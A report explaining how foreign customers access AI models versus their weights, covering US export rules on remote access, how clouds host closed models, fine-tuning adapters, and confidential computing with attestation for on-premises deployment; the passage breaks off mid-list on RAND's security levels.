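# Remote access to AI model weights by foreign cloud customers, and the contracts that forbid it

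## Using a model and holding its weights

An AI developer can sell foreign customers the use of a model without giving them the model itself. The customer sends questions over a network and receives answers, while the model's weights, the file used to produce those answers, stay on a machine the customer does not control. Leading American developers usually sell abroad this way. Export rules and contract terms determine who may access what from another country. One such term is the no-remote-access commitment, a promise that named classes of people or companies will not access specified chips, models or weights over a network. The excluded companies are usually headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

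A lawyer may use "remote access" to mean renting chips in someone else's data centre, an engineer to mean querying a model, and a security officer to mean logging in to the server that stores the model's file. Most of the rules and clauses in force concern renting chips, even when the headline is about AI models.

### Weights and inference

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The developer's software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the text well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, defines weights as the parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different parts of its input. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent their theft, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI".

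Once training ends, the weights are a fairly portable file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model, published in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. With a language model, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the question into short pieces and turns each piece into numbers. The machine then puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications with the weights, which produces a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights stay the same throughout, and the customer receives only text.

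To run a model without its developer, a person needs suitable chips and slightly more than the weights. The definition of an open-weight model in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) covers everything needed except the chips: the complete weights, the tokenizer, a description of the model's architecture (roughly, which multiplications happen in which order) and enough code to run the model on any input.

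That independence is why developers guard the file. A holder can run the model at any time for any purpose, and can also change or copy it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, finds these safeguards much easier to remove when a model's weights are available, because a holder can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their own choosing) until it stops refusing. If the weights have been published, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall copies that other people have already saved.

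A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. Customers normally use it through hosted access, which means they reach the model through an app or an API (an interface for other software) while someone else holds the weights. The provider can monitor how customers use the model and roll out a fix to all of them at once. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. This changes how the model behaves, but it is still hosted access because the provider keeps the altered weights.

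A provider can also stop offering hosted access. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling two new models for all customers on the day it received a US export order. A developer has no comparable way to disable weights stored on someone else's disk. A developer that sells hosted access can still publish the weights later, but it cannot return to hosted access alone after publishing them.

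### Three objects of remote access

The law deals most with computing power. In compute rental, or infrastructure as a service, a customer rents chips over a network and runs its own software on them. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that "remote access" generally means this, though the US rule it describes doesn't define the term. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, issued that rule in November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS mainly had in mind a company in China that rents large amounts of American-based computing power from a data centre in a third country.

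Buying remote access to a model is different from renting chips. A software firm in Jakarta that sends its users' questions to Anthropic's model Claude through the API has remote access to a model. Claude runs on chips, but the firm does not choose what runs on them and could not load its own program.

Remote access to weights means being able to download the file that contains them. A developer's engineer who works from abroad with a login to the storage server has this access, and so does an intruder who steals the login. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but doubts that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers. The National Law Review describes a January 2026 American rule on the sale of certain Nvidia chips to China, under which cloud companies receiving the chips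 must commit not to transfer model weights trained on them.

Someone who has a model's weights can run the model once they find chips. Someone who rents chips gets only the weights of models they train themselves or download from public sources. A user of hosted access gets neither the weights nor control over the chips. A promise about one of these three kinds of access may therefore leave the others unrestricted. For example, a clause that forbids Chinese companies to rent a data centre's chips does not forbid them to use a model that runs on those chips, unless it says so. BIS closed part of this gap in its November rule, which also covers customers that rent chips and use them to train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries.

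### A bank in Malaysia

A hypothetical customer, a bank headquartered in Kuala Lumpur, illustrates the differences. Malaysian investors own most of the bank, and a Chinese insurance group owns 15 per cent. The bank has three plans for AI.

A bank rents 64 Nvidia H100 chips in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, to detect fraud. It downloads gpt-oss-120b, fine-tunes it on past transactions and runs it there. In this arrangement, called compute rental, the bank holds the weights, including those it has altered, and the data centre holds the chips. If the data centre ends the lease, the bank's work is disrupted for about a week while it moves the weights to another data centre.

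The bank's Chinese shareholder matters, but probably not enough to bring the bank under BIS's restrictions on advanced chips. Those restrictions apply to companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. These are called D:5 companies, after the country group's label in the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance that the restrictions cover a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they operate. The bank is not a subsidiary of any company, so they do not cover it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the November rule more broadly, as covering companies that Chinese persons or entities own or control.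 Even on that reading, a 15 per cent stake is probably too small, unless the insurance group has some other means of controlling the bank.

But the bank will have to answer questions about its ownership. Under the same rule, companies must scrutinise customers with "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A minority stake fits those words, so the data centre will want to see the share register. The size of the rental should ease its concerns somewhat. The licence requirement starts at the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the bank's 64 are about a twelfth of that.

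The bank next plans to answer customers' letters in Malay, so it buys hosted access to a closed American model from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. Each letter, including any account details in it, goes to the developer's servers, which return a draft reply. The bank doesn't hold the model's weights, so if the developer, the reseller or the US government withdraws the service, the drafts stop immediately and the bank can't move the model elsewhere.

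So the bank also asks for a copy of the closed model's weights to keep in its own machine room, where account data would never have to leave the building and nobody in another country could turn the model off. The developer will most likely refuse, or offer an arrangement that doesn't give the bank a readable file. The Chinese shareholder will come up in that conversation, though it may be the wrong thing to worry about. A contractor who maintains the servers could copy the file regardless of who owns shares in the bank, while a director appointed by the insurance group would have no login to the servers.

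### Who stands between the developer and the customer

The letter-answering service involves parties the bank may not notice. The developer trained the model and decides who may use it. A cloud provider supplies the computing power and sometimes sells the developer's model alongside its own services. A data centre operator runs the building, including its electricity and cooling, and may own the chips or only house them for a cloud provider. The reseller buys access in bulk and sells it on, often inside a product of its own. The bank is the customer, and the people who wrote the letters are in a sense the bank's own customers, whom a contract may or may not mention.

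The US government decides which exports need a licence. Malaysia also has an interest in what happens in Johor. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

The developer usually controls the weights and stores copies on servers in the United States, either its own or a cloud provider's. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights of the leading American closed models typically never leave US territory, and that only access to their capability crosses the border. The reseller pays for this access but has no copy of the weights.

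### What counts as an export

American law on all this sits mainly in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS enforces. An item can be "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over it, and still need no licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The basic terms come from BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* and from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*:

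- An export is the sending or taking of an item out of the United States in any manner.
- A reexport is the sending or taking of such an item from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change in who uses the item, or for what, within one foreign country.
- A release to a foreign person happens when someone who is not a US person learns controlled technology or source code by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange.

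A release can count as an export even if nothing leaves the United States. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a visiting foreign engineer, BIS treats this as an export to the engineer's country, called a deemed export. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, says this is the country where the person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency.

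Suppose the bank did get its copy of the closed model and the EAR covered the file. Sending it from Virginia to Kuala Lumpur would be an export. If the bank then copied it to a branch in Jakarta, that would be a reexport, and if it sold the server with the file on it to another Malaysian company, that would be an in-country transfer. The terms fit well because in each case the file goes to a new country or a new owner.

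They fit the bank's other two plans badly. When it rents chips in Johor, the chips stay there. For years BIS advised that the rules did not cover a seller of computing capacity, because the seller was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The November rule departs from that advice for large rentals to D:5 companies. When the bank uses the hosted model, it sends a letter and receives a draft, and lawyers disagree about whether that can be an export.

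### Two interests that collide

The developer wants to control every copy of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a rival that obtained the weights would have the model for almost nothing. The developer's government also wants few copies in few places, because it would like to decide which foreign companies and armies have the most capable systems. It can hardly do that once the weights are out of the developer's control.

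Foreign customers want continued access to the service and control over their own data. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France raised the issue of continued access with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he told them that a sudden American shut-off would hurt the American companies as well as the economies that build on their models. Holding the weights would give a customer both continued access and control over its data, which is why the bank asked.

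Inference requires the weights and the customer's question to be on the same machine, and with ordinary hardware, whoever runs that machine can read both. If the model runs on the developer's server, the bank must trust the developer with its account data, and if it runs in the bank's machine room, the developer must trust the bank and its contractors with the weights. Confidential computing is meant to avoid this problem by using hardware that keeps data and code encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read them.

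The bank could instead download a model whose weights are freely available. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, judged one such Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. For answering letters, a six-month lag may well be tolerable. This alternative weakens the developer's bargaining position when it refuses the bank a copy. It also matters for US policy, because a foreign customer who cannot get dependable terms for an American model may settle for a Chinese one that no one else can switch off.

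## Serving a model from the provider's own servers

When the bank in Kuala Lumpur uses a hosted model, it can be hard to tell whose server generates the reply, because the company that bills the bank may not be the one that runs the server.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the bank wants to answer a customer who disputes a card fee. For simplicity, the bank in this example doesn't use the reseller and buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's cloud that sells AI models.

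The bank's software must first identify itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, it can send an API key, which is a long secret string, or an access token from Microsoft's identity service, which typically expires after an hour. Google's cloud works similarly, and the customer's own administrator must also give each user permission to request predictions from a model, according to Google Cloud. The bank then has a credential and a web address for its requests, but neither gives it access to the storage that holds the model's file.

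A key identifies an account but reveals little about the person using it. The US export order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

Next, the letter travels over an encrypted connection to the server, which decrypts it. On Foundry, the bank can choose between a worldwide version of Claude and one that keeps inference within the United States, but neither guarantees that the letter stays in Malaysia.

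The service may reject the request before the model runs, for instance because the bank has exceeded its rate limit. Some services also screen the text. Microsoft checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time on the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's. If a request fails one of these checks, the bank usually gets an error message.

The server then runs the model, normally with the weights already in its chips' memory, because loading hundreds of gigabytes for each letter would take far too long. The same copy serves many customers. The calculation also produces a lot of intermediate data about the letter, which the bank never receives, though the provider may keep some of it for a while. Google says in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* that it stores such data from its own Gemini models for up to 24 hours by default to speed up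 later requests.

The customer receives the draft reply, a count of how much text the model processed, and some identifiers that help support staff trace the request. A sample request to Claude in Google's documentation caps the answer at 300 tokens (pieces of text), which is roughly 200 words, or a kilobyte or two. A customer who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model on them, but this doesn't give the customer the original model's weights.

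### When another company's cloud sells the model

Many companies already buy their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and want their AI models on the same bill. So developers sell closed models through these clouds, and sometimes have to give the cloud company a copy of the weights.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this in Bedrock, its service for hosted models. AWS's *Data protection* describes a separate "model deployment account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. An account here is a walled-off part of the cloud with its own permissions. After the developer delivers its model to AWS, Bedrock copies it into these accounts, which the developer can't access. AWS mentions copying only "inference and training software", not weights, but the software would be useless without them. Poolside, a developer whose models run on Bedrock, says explicitly that models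 are stored in encrypted form in the deployment account.

Isolating the account therefore keeps the weights away from the customer and the customer's prompts away from the developer. However, the developer no longer holds every copy of its own model. Some AWS regions are outside the United States, so a copy may end up abroad if the developer agrees.

Microsoft's catalogue contains two arrangements. Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models, in an environment that does not interact with any service OpenAI runs. Anthropic runs the service for Claude, and the customer chooses whether it runs on Microsoft's infrastructure ("Hosted on Azure") or Anthropic's ("Hosted on Anthropic"). A bank that used both GPT and Claude through Foundry would be sending its letters to two different operators. The marketing doesn't make this easy to see. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*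 says that Claude "runs in your Azure environment", and two sentences later that Anthropic operates the inference.

Fable and Mythos, the most restricted Claude models, are available on Foundry only in the "Hosted on Anthropic" form. But AWS also sells Fable through Bedrock, so Anthropic can't have a general policy of keeping its most sensitive weights on its own infrastructure.

Google and AWS each offer two ways to use Claude as well. Google Cloud labels its versions "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed", and recommends the Google-managed version to customers who want their data processed within Google's boundary. Google's guide to partner models doesn't specify where the weights of that version are stored or which staff can access them. AWS (2026) sells Claude through Bedrock and through a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS.

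### Who sees the prompts

Cloud providers usually promise that a model's developer never sees what customers send. Microsoft promises this for OpenAI's models, and Google for partner models in general. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* makes the same promise for models that Microsoft hosts and bills by use, though Microsoft may give the developer the customer's contact details and usage volume. Claude on Foundry is an exception even when it runs on Microsoft's machines, because Anthropic can review content that its safety systems have flagged.

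In June 2026, AWS dropped the promise for Fable 5 on Bedrock. To use the model, customers had to turn on a setting that let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), this data had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model on Bedrock. Google Cloud also required data sharing, and in August 2026 it still listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as models whose users must agree to share data with Anthropic.

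AWS has since changed its policy. Under its current *Data retention* policy, AWS keeps the prompts and answers for Fable models for up to 30 days, has its own staff do any human review, and sends nothing to Anthropic. The old setting still exists, but it no longer causes any sharing.

So within months, the developer went from seeing customers' data to not seeing it, for the same model on the same cloud. This change didn't require moving the weights. A bank that cares whether the developer sees its data should have the answer written into its contract, since documentation can change at any time.

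Some customers can avoid the 30-day retention too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promises members of the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme that AWS will retain nothing until the end of 2026. After that, AWS will retain their traffic as well, but it plans to let them use their own encryption keys and storage. If AWS suspects any other customer of breaching the terms, it writes to the email address on the account and may suspend the customer if they don't reply.

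### Fine-tuning as a service

If the drafts are good but don't sound like the bank, the bank can upload 3,000 past letters paired with its staff's replies. The provider trains the model on them and serves the result through the same kind of interface as before. At Microsoft, an automated test checks the tuned model for harmful answers before it is served, and the service records only whether the model may be deployed.

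The provider can do the training by adjusting all the weights, which produces a second file as large as the first, or by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on called an adapter. Google Cloud says that its base model stays "frozen" and that anything learned from the customer's data goes into an "adaptive layer" in the customer's own instance.

Low-rank adaptation, a common type of adapter, can add relatively few numbers to a model. For example, one layer's weights might form a grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The provider leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. When the model runs, it uses W + BA in place of W. B and A together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. The provider can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory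 and apply a different customer's adapter to each request.

Microsoft calls tuned models "your models that stay in your tenant", a tenant being the customer's own section of the cloud. In practice, the bank gets exclusive use of the tuned model and can add its own encryption key or delete the model at any time, but it can't download the model.

Unlike most owners of a file, the bank can't take a copy of its adapter when it leaves the service. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so it becomes useless if the developer retires that model. The bank would still have its 3,000 examples and could pay to tune a replacement, but the replacement might behave differently.

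In Johor, by contrast, the bank holds the weights it tuned for fraud detection and can take them to another cloud. To move, it mostly has to upload files. Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights* lists the weights, the tokenizer and a few smaller files. But the bank can only start from models whose weights are available, so it can't get a tuned Claude this way.

In a middle case, Google Cloud lets customers buy a licence for certain closed models and run them inside their own project, on chips they pay for, with what Google calls "full control over the deployment environment". But customers can't export the weights, so they never hold the file.

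### What keeps the weights in place

The basic controls are the ones a company would use for any valuable file. The company keeps the file in a separate account, gives as few people as possible access to that account, records who uses it, and limits what data can be transferred out.

AWS has published the most detail on staff access. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, its December 2025 post about the software that runs models on Bedrock, says AWS operators normally get access only to the systems a task requires, for as long as they need it. AWS logs and audits access to any system that holds customer data. Mantle is more restrictive, because AWS left out the tools engineers would use to sign in to the machines and allows only software updates with a valid signature. The parts that handle weights also rely on attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating what software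 it is running.

AWS calls this "zero operator access", but it makes the claim only about customer data, meaning prompts and answers, and not about weights. A machine that nobody can sign in to should also protect the weights in its memory. But the weights must also be sent from the developer to AWS and stored somewhere, and the post covers neither step. Even for customer data, the claim now has exceptions, since AWS staff may review traffic to the Fable models.

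Microsoft's published procedure also concerns prompts. When its monitoring system flags possible abuse, authorised employees can look up the text by its request number, from specially secured workstations and after a team manager has approved it. This would be a sensible way to guard weights as well, but Microsoft does not say whether it protects them this way.

The customer can log its own requests, and Anthropic recommends keeping at least 30 days of logs. These would help the bank discover that someone had stolen its API key, but only the provider's internal logs could reveal that an engineer at the cloud company had copied the model's file. Logs don't prevent copying, but they help afterwards if someone reads them and the thief couldn't edit them.

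Limits on outgoing data can stop a copy of the weights in progress. The provider can let a server that holds weights contact only a few approved destinations, and can cap how much data it sends. The cap is practical because the model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Google Cloud offers customers a related control as one of several ways to secure their own models and training data. It is a perimeter around their cloud resources that is meant to stop data from leaving.

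All of these controls depend on the people who can change them. If Mantle runs only signed software, an intruder will target whoever can sign it, because a signed update that sends out the weights would pass the check. AWS says it guards against actions that would disable or bypass its controls. Outsiders can't verify this, and a developer that sells through Bedrock presumably relies on its contract and on audits.

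Accidental misconfiguration by a customer mostly exposes prompts or causes them to be retained. A bank might switch retention off on Bedrock, for example, without noticing that the setting covers only one region and that the model's default still applies in the others. Mistakes are more serious where the weights sit on machines that the customer manages, as in one of Microsoft's deployment options. Microsoft warns that it doesn't scan every model in its catalogue for vulnerabilities that could leak data, and advises customers to put such deployments on a private network. A provider could expose the model's file to unauthorized people by setting one wrong permission on a storage folder.

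A contract can also give a customer the weights even when every control works as intended. Microsoft's standard documentation rules out downloading a tuned model, but a large customer may negotiate its own terms. The bank's lawyers could well ask for the right to export "any model trained on the bank's data" so that the bank can change suppliers. If the provider trained an adapter, the clause might cover only a small file that does nothing without the base model. But if the provider adjusted all the weights, the bank would get a complete, slightly altered copy of the closed model. The developer should find out which kind of tuning the contract covers before anyone signs.

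## Running a closed model abroad or on a customer's hardware

The bank's third request was for a copy of a closed model in its own machine room, so that no letter would leave the building. Until recently, a customer like this mostly had to settle for an openly released model. Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud* made this point about organisations with strict data rules in 2025. That year, Google announced that it would offer Gemini, its family of closed models, on customers' premises. Google now sells the service, and NVIDIA has published a design that lets other developers do something similar with NVIDIA chips. In that design, the customer's building contains an encrypted copy of the weights, which the customer can use but not read.

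### Why developers send weights abroad

One reason to run a model abroad is to reduce delay for users there. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a question from Kuala Lumpur to Virginia and its answer spend at least 150 milliseconds in transit, which a caller talking to a voice assistant might notice. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives real-time applications as a reason to put models in data centres close to their users. Factories may also produce more data than they want to send overseas. One manufacturer quoted by Google Cloud runs Gemini locally to analyse data from its connected devices.

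Another reason is data-residency laws, which require certain records, often medical or financial ones, to stay in the country. Inference needs the weights and the input on the same machine, so the weights must be in that country too. NVIDIA said in 2025 that residency and security rules had kept some customers in government, health care and finance from using Gemini at all. If a rule only requires data to stay in Malaysia, a bank can use any data centre there and doesn't need its own machine.

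Some governments want air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, for classified work. Even an encrypted link to a foreign company may be unacceptable for such work. According to Techzine, the US government had already approved the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, the product that runs Gemini on customers' premises, for Secret and Top Secret projects. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the product's early adopters. Nobody can turn off an air-gapped machine from abroad, which may also appeal to governments that remember Anthropic disabling two models in June 2026.

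Customers also have a commercial reason to run a model on their own machines. NVIDIA tells them that doing so makes them less dependent on pay-per-use APIs and makes their costs easier to predict.

### A foreign region run by the provider

The smallest step is for a cloud company to run the model in one of its data centres abroad. The company owns or leases the building, and its employees administer the machines. For the bank, this works like ordinary hosted access with a shorter delay. The regional copies of models on Amazon's Bedrock are an example.

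Either the developer or the cloud company holds the decryption keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a key service from the same cloud the most convenient choice, but note that this gives one company both the encrypted file and the means of decrypting it. Whoever controls the developer's account there can change the rules on who may decrypt the file. The copy may need an export licence, and the developer must also consider local courts and police, who have more power over a building in their own country than over one in Virginia.

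A developer that doesn't want to rely on the cloud company's staff can rent whole machines and run all the software on them itself. NVIDIA sells a version of its protection for this, called confidential bare metal. According to NVIDIA, the developer then doesn't have to trust the owner of the infrastructure but still has to trust its own administrators. This version therefore does little to stop a dishonest engineer at the developer.

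Apple is taking a related approach with Private Cloud Compute, which handles iPhone requests too demanding for the phone. NVIDIA describes Apple's security design running on Google Cloud, with NVIDIA's chips doing the inference. Apple had built its own servers for this purpose, but was evidently willing to use a competitor's data centres once it could check what ran there.

### A local partner's data centre

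The building can also belong to a third company. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini from its own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. The April 2026 press release, carried in TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), calls this "on-premises" even though the premises are Cirrascale's. A contract that uses the phrase may therefore not mean the customer's own premises.

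Google Cloud says its product manages the infrastructure, while the partner presumably handles electricity, access to the room and repairs, using staff the developer didn't hire. The developer or someone it appoints should keep the decryption keys, because otherwise the partner has everything it needs to read the weights. If the partner is foreign, the contract may also have to cover its ownership and its other customers, as Microsoft's agreement with the Emirati company G42 does.

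A partner in Johor might be the most practical choice for the bank. The bank's letters would stay in Malaysia, and it wouldn't have to run its own AI chips, which need far more power and cooling than a bank's usual servers.

### A machine on the customer's premises

A bank that insists on running the model in its own machine room owns or leases the building and may own the chips too. Google lets customers buy the NVIDIA systems for Gemini through Google or through their usual supplier. Google Distributed Cloud comes in a connected version and an air-gapped one, and Google manages both. In April 2026, Google Cloud, which already supported air-gapped customers, announced a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models, its lighter and faster line, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips for connected customers.

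NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the company that owns the data from the "platform operator", which runs the physical machines, and the "key-release authority", which decides when a machine may have the model's key. The bank could be both data owner and operator, or hire a contractor as operator. Neither the data owner nor the operator gets the key or a readable copy of the weights. The developer writes the policy for releasing the key but gets no access to the bank's databases or logs.

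Some developers already use NVIDIA's protection on customers' premises. NVIDIA lists SpaceXAI, which develops Grok and works with the computer maker Dell, and Deepgram, which makes voice models for regulated industries.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Encrypting model weights in storage and in transit is routine, but they normally have to be decrypted when the model runs because the chips multiply the actual numbers. On an ordinary machine, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", according to Cohere's *Security Model*. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they weren't mature enough for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

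Confidential computing relies on the processor instead. The processor encrypts part of the machine's memory with keys that the rest of the machine can't access. The protected part, called a trusted execution environment, is often a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs inside a physical one (the host).

Suppose the developer agrees to the bank's request and follows NVIDIA's design. It first encrypts the weights, commonly with two keys. One encrypts the large file, and the second encrypts the first key, so the key service handles only a few bytes and never receives the weights. The developer can then send the encrypted file to Kuala Lumpur, where the bank can store it on an ordinary disk. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls such an encrypted package "inert" until it reaches an approved machine.

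Next, the bank's server starts a protected virtual machine containing a loader, a program that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. The loader holds no secrets, so the bank may inspect it. An Intel or AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the multiplication, have their own protected memory and exchange encrypted data with the processor.

The next step is attestation, in which the system gives a verifier signed evidence about its software and hardware. During startup, the system computes a hash of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one byte. The processor signs a report containing such hashes, and the GPU adds a report about itself. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip at manufacture and that no software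 can read. The evidence must include a random number that the verifier has just issued, which stops anyone from submitting an old report.

The key service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists the grounds for refusal, which include stale evidence, unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature and a revoked certificate.

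If everything matches, the service releases the key. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the signed report includes a public key that the protected virtual machine generated for this exchange. The service encrypts the model's key with this public key, so only that virtual machine can decrypt it. The bank's host relays the encrypted key but cannot read it. The loader then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the model can start answering letters.

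According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), the hardware destroys the keys that protected the memory when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The bank still has the encrypted file but must go through attestation again to use it.

### Withholding the key later

The developer can set the key service to refuse the bank's next request. But NVIDIA says attestation typically happens only once, at startup, so a machine that is already running could keep answering letters until someone restarts it. Anthropic's same-day shutdown of its hosted models might therefore not have worked on a copy in the bank's machine room.

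A developer that wants a faster stop could require the loader to renew its permission at intervals. If the bank's loader had to renew every 24 hours, the model would stop within a day of a refusal. It would also stop whenever the bank lost its connection to the key service for a day. The bank might reasonably object to that, so the two sides would have to negotiate the interval.

An air-gapped machine can't contact a key service outside the building, so either the site has its own key service or someone brings the key in. The developer could, for example, issue a key that works for three months and send a technician to renew it, but it can't stop the model before the key expires. It also can't fix faults in the model promptly, because someone has to deliver each update by hand.

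### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key service. The first is the cloud company's own service, which has the weakness described above. The second is a machine that belongs to the developer, perhaps in another cloud. This removes the dependence on the cloud company, but the developer has to build the service securely, protect its connection to the bank and write software that checks attestation reports correctly. The two companies warn that all of this may be hard to engineer.

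The third location for the key is inside the protected environment, which generates the key and never releases it, so nobody outside can steal it. This gives the best protection against theft, but the developer seems to lose the ability to stop the model by having an outside service refuse the key. The developer would need another way to stop it, such as an expiry date in the loader.

For particularly risky models, the paper also suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. An intruder then has fewer chances to request the key. But after a power cut at 3 a.m., the bank's model might stay down until someone at the developer connected the service. The paper also recommends logging every use of the key service to trace illicit uses.

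### What both sides still have to trust

The developer and the bank both have to trust the chip makers. If a manufacturer's signing key leaked, someone could forge attestation reports. NVIDIA also runs an online service that checks its chips' reports. If a key service relies on it, a fault in that service or a revoked certificate could keep the bank from restarting its model, even if the bank and the developer had no dispute.

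The developer and the bank also have to trust the loader. Attestation shows that the machine is running the approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. A flawed loader could leak the developer's weights or the bank's letters. So Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. One way is for the developer and the bank to each compile the program and check that the results are identical.

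NVIDIA takes a less strict view. It says that in practice the parties can agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted review of each other's code, though demanding customers may still want a source review or an outside audit. For a leading model, the stricter approach seems worth the effort, especially since Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one well-designed loader can serve many models and may rarely need to change.

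NVIDIA acknowledges that its design doesn't cover some threats, including vulnerable inference software, a malicious software image supplied by the developer, an application that logs the customer's prompts, and a compromised administrator at the key service. It also doesn't cover side channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. The operator can always turn the machine off or refuse to start it.

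In NVIDIA's design, the developer also doesn't see prompts or answers, so it can't see how the customer uses the model. The bank wants that privacy, but it conflicts with the safety reviews that some developers demand, as Anthropic at first did for Fable 5 on Bedrock. A developer with such a policy would have to drop it, automate the checks inside the protected environment, or keep its most capable models off customers' premises.

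### What physical possession changes

Confidential computing is mainly designed to stop someone with an administrator's login from reading memory through software. The contractor who maintains the bank's servers could have copied an ordinary model file in minutes, but if the model is protected, the same login gives access only to the encrypted file.

But the contractor also has physical access to the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's protection covers "basic" physical attacks, such as listening devices on the connections between chips, but not "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's newer *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the things its design doesn't protect against, without distinguishing basic attacks from sophisticated ones. A cautious developer should rely on the newer document.

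In a data centre run by a large cloud company, guards, cameras and visitor logs make up for some of this. The company also has little reason to attack its own machines, since it would lose customers if anyone found out. On the bank's premises, the people who control physical access may be the people the developer is worried about. They can work on the machine for as long as they like, and if they take it offline first, the developer will see only that the customer has stopped connecting. A developer could ask for tamper-evident seals or surprise inspections. It could also send older models, whose loss would do less damage.

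A model installed at forty sites is only about as safe as the least secure one, because a thief needs just one copy. Installing it at a bank as well adds little risk if the bank's machine room is as well guarded as the other sites, but the developer would have to inspect the room to know.

### RAND's security levels and what followed

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that developers can use in such decisions. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, systems at the top two levels can withstand theft attempts by attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. RAND recommends these two levels for models with dangerous capabilities.

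For SL4 and SL5, the report strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, under three conditions:

- The protected environment has defences against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in that environment and stays there.
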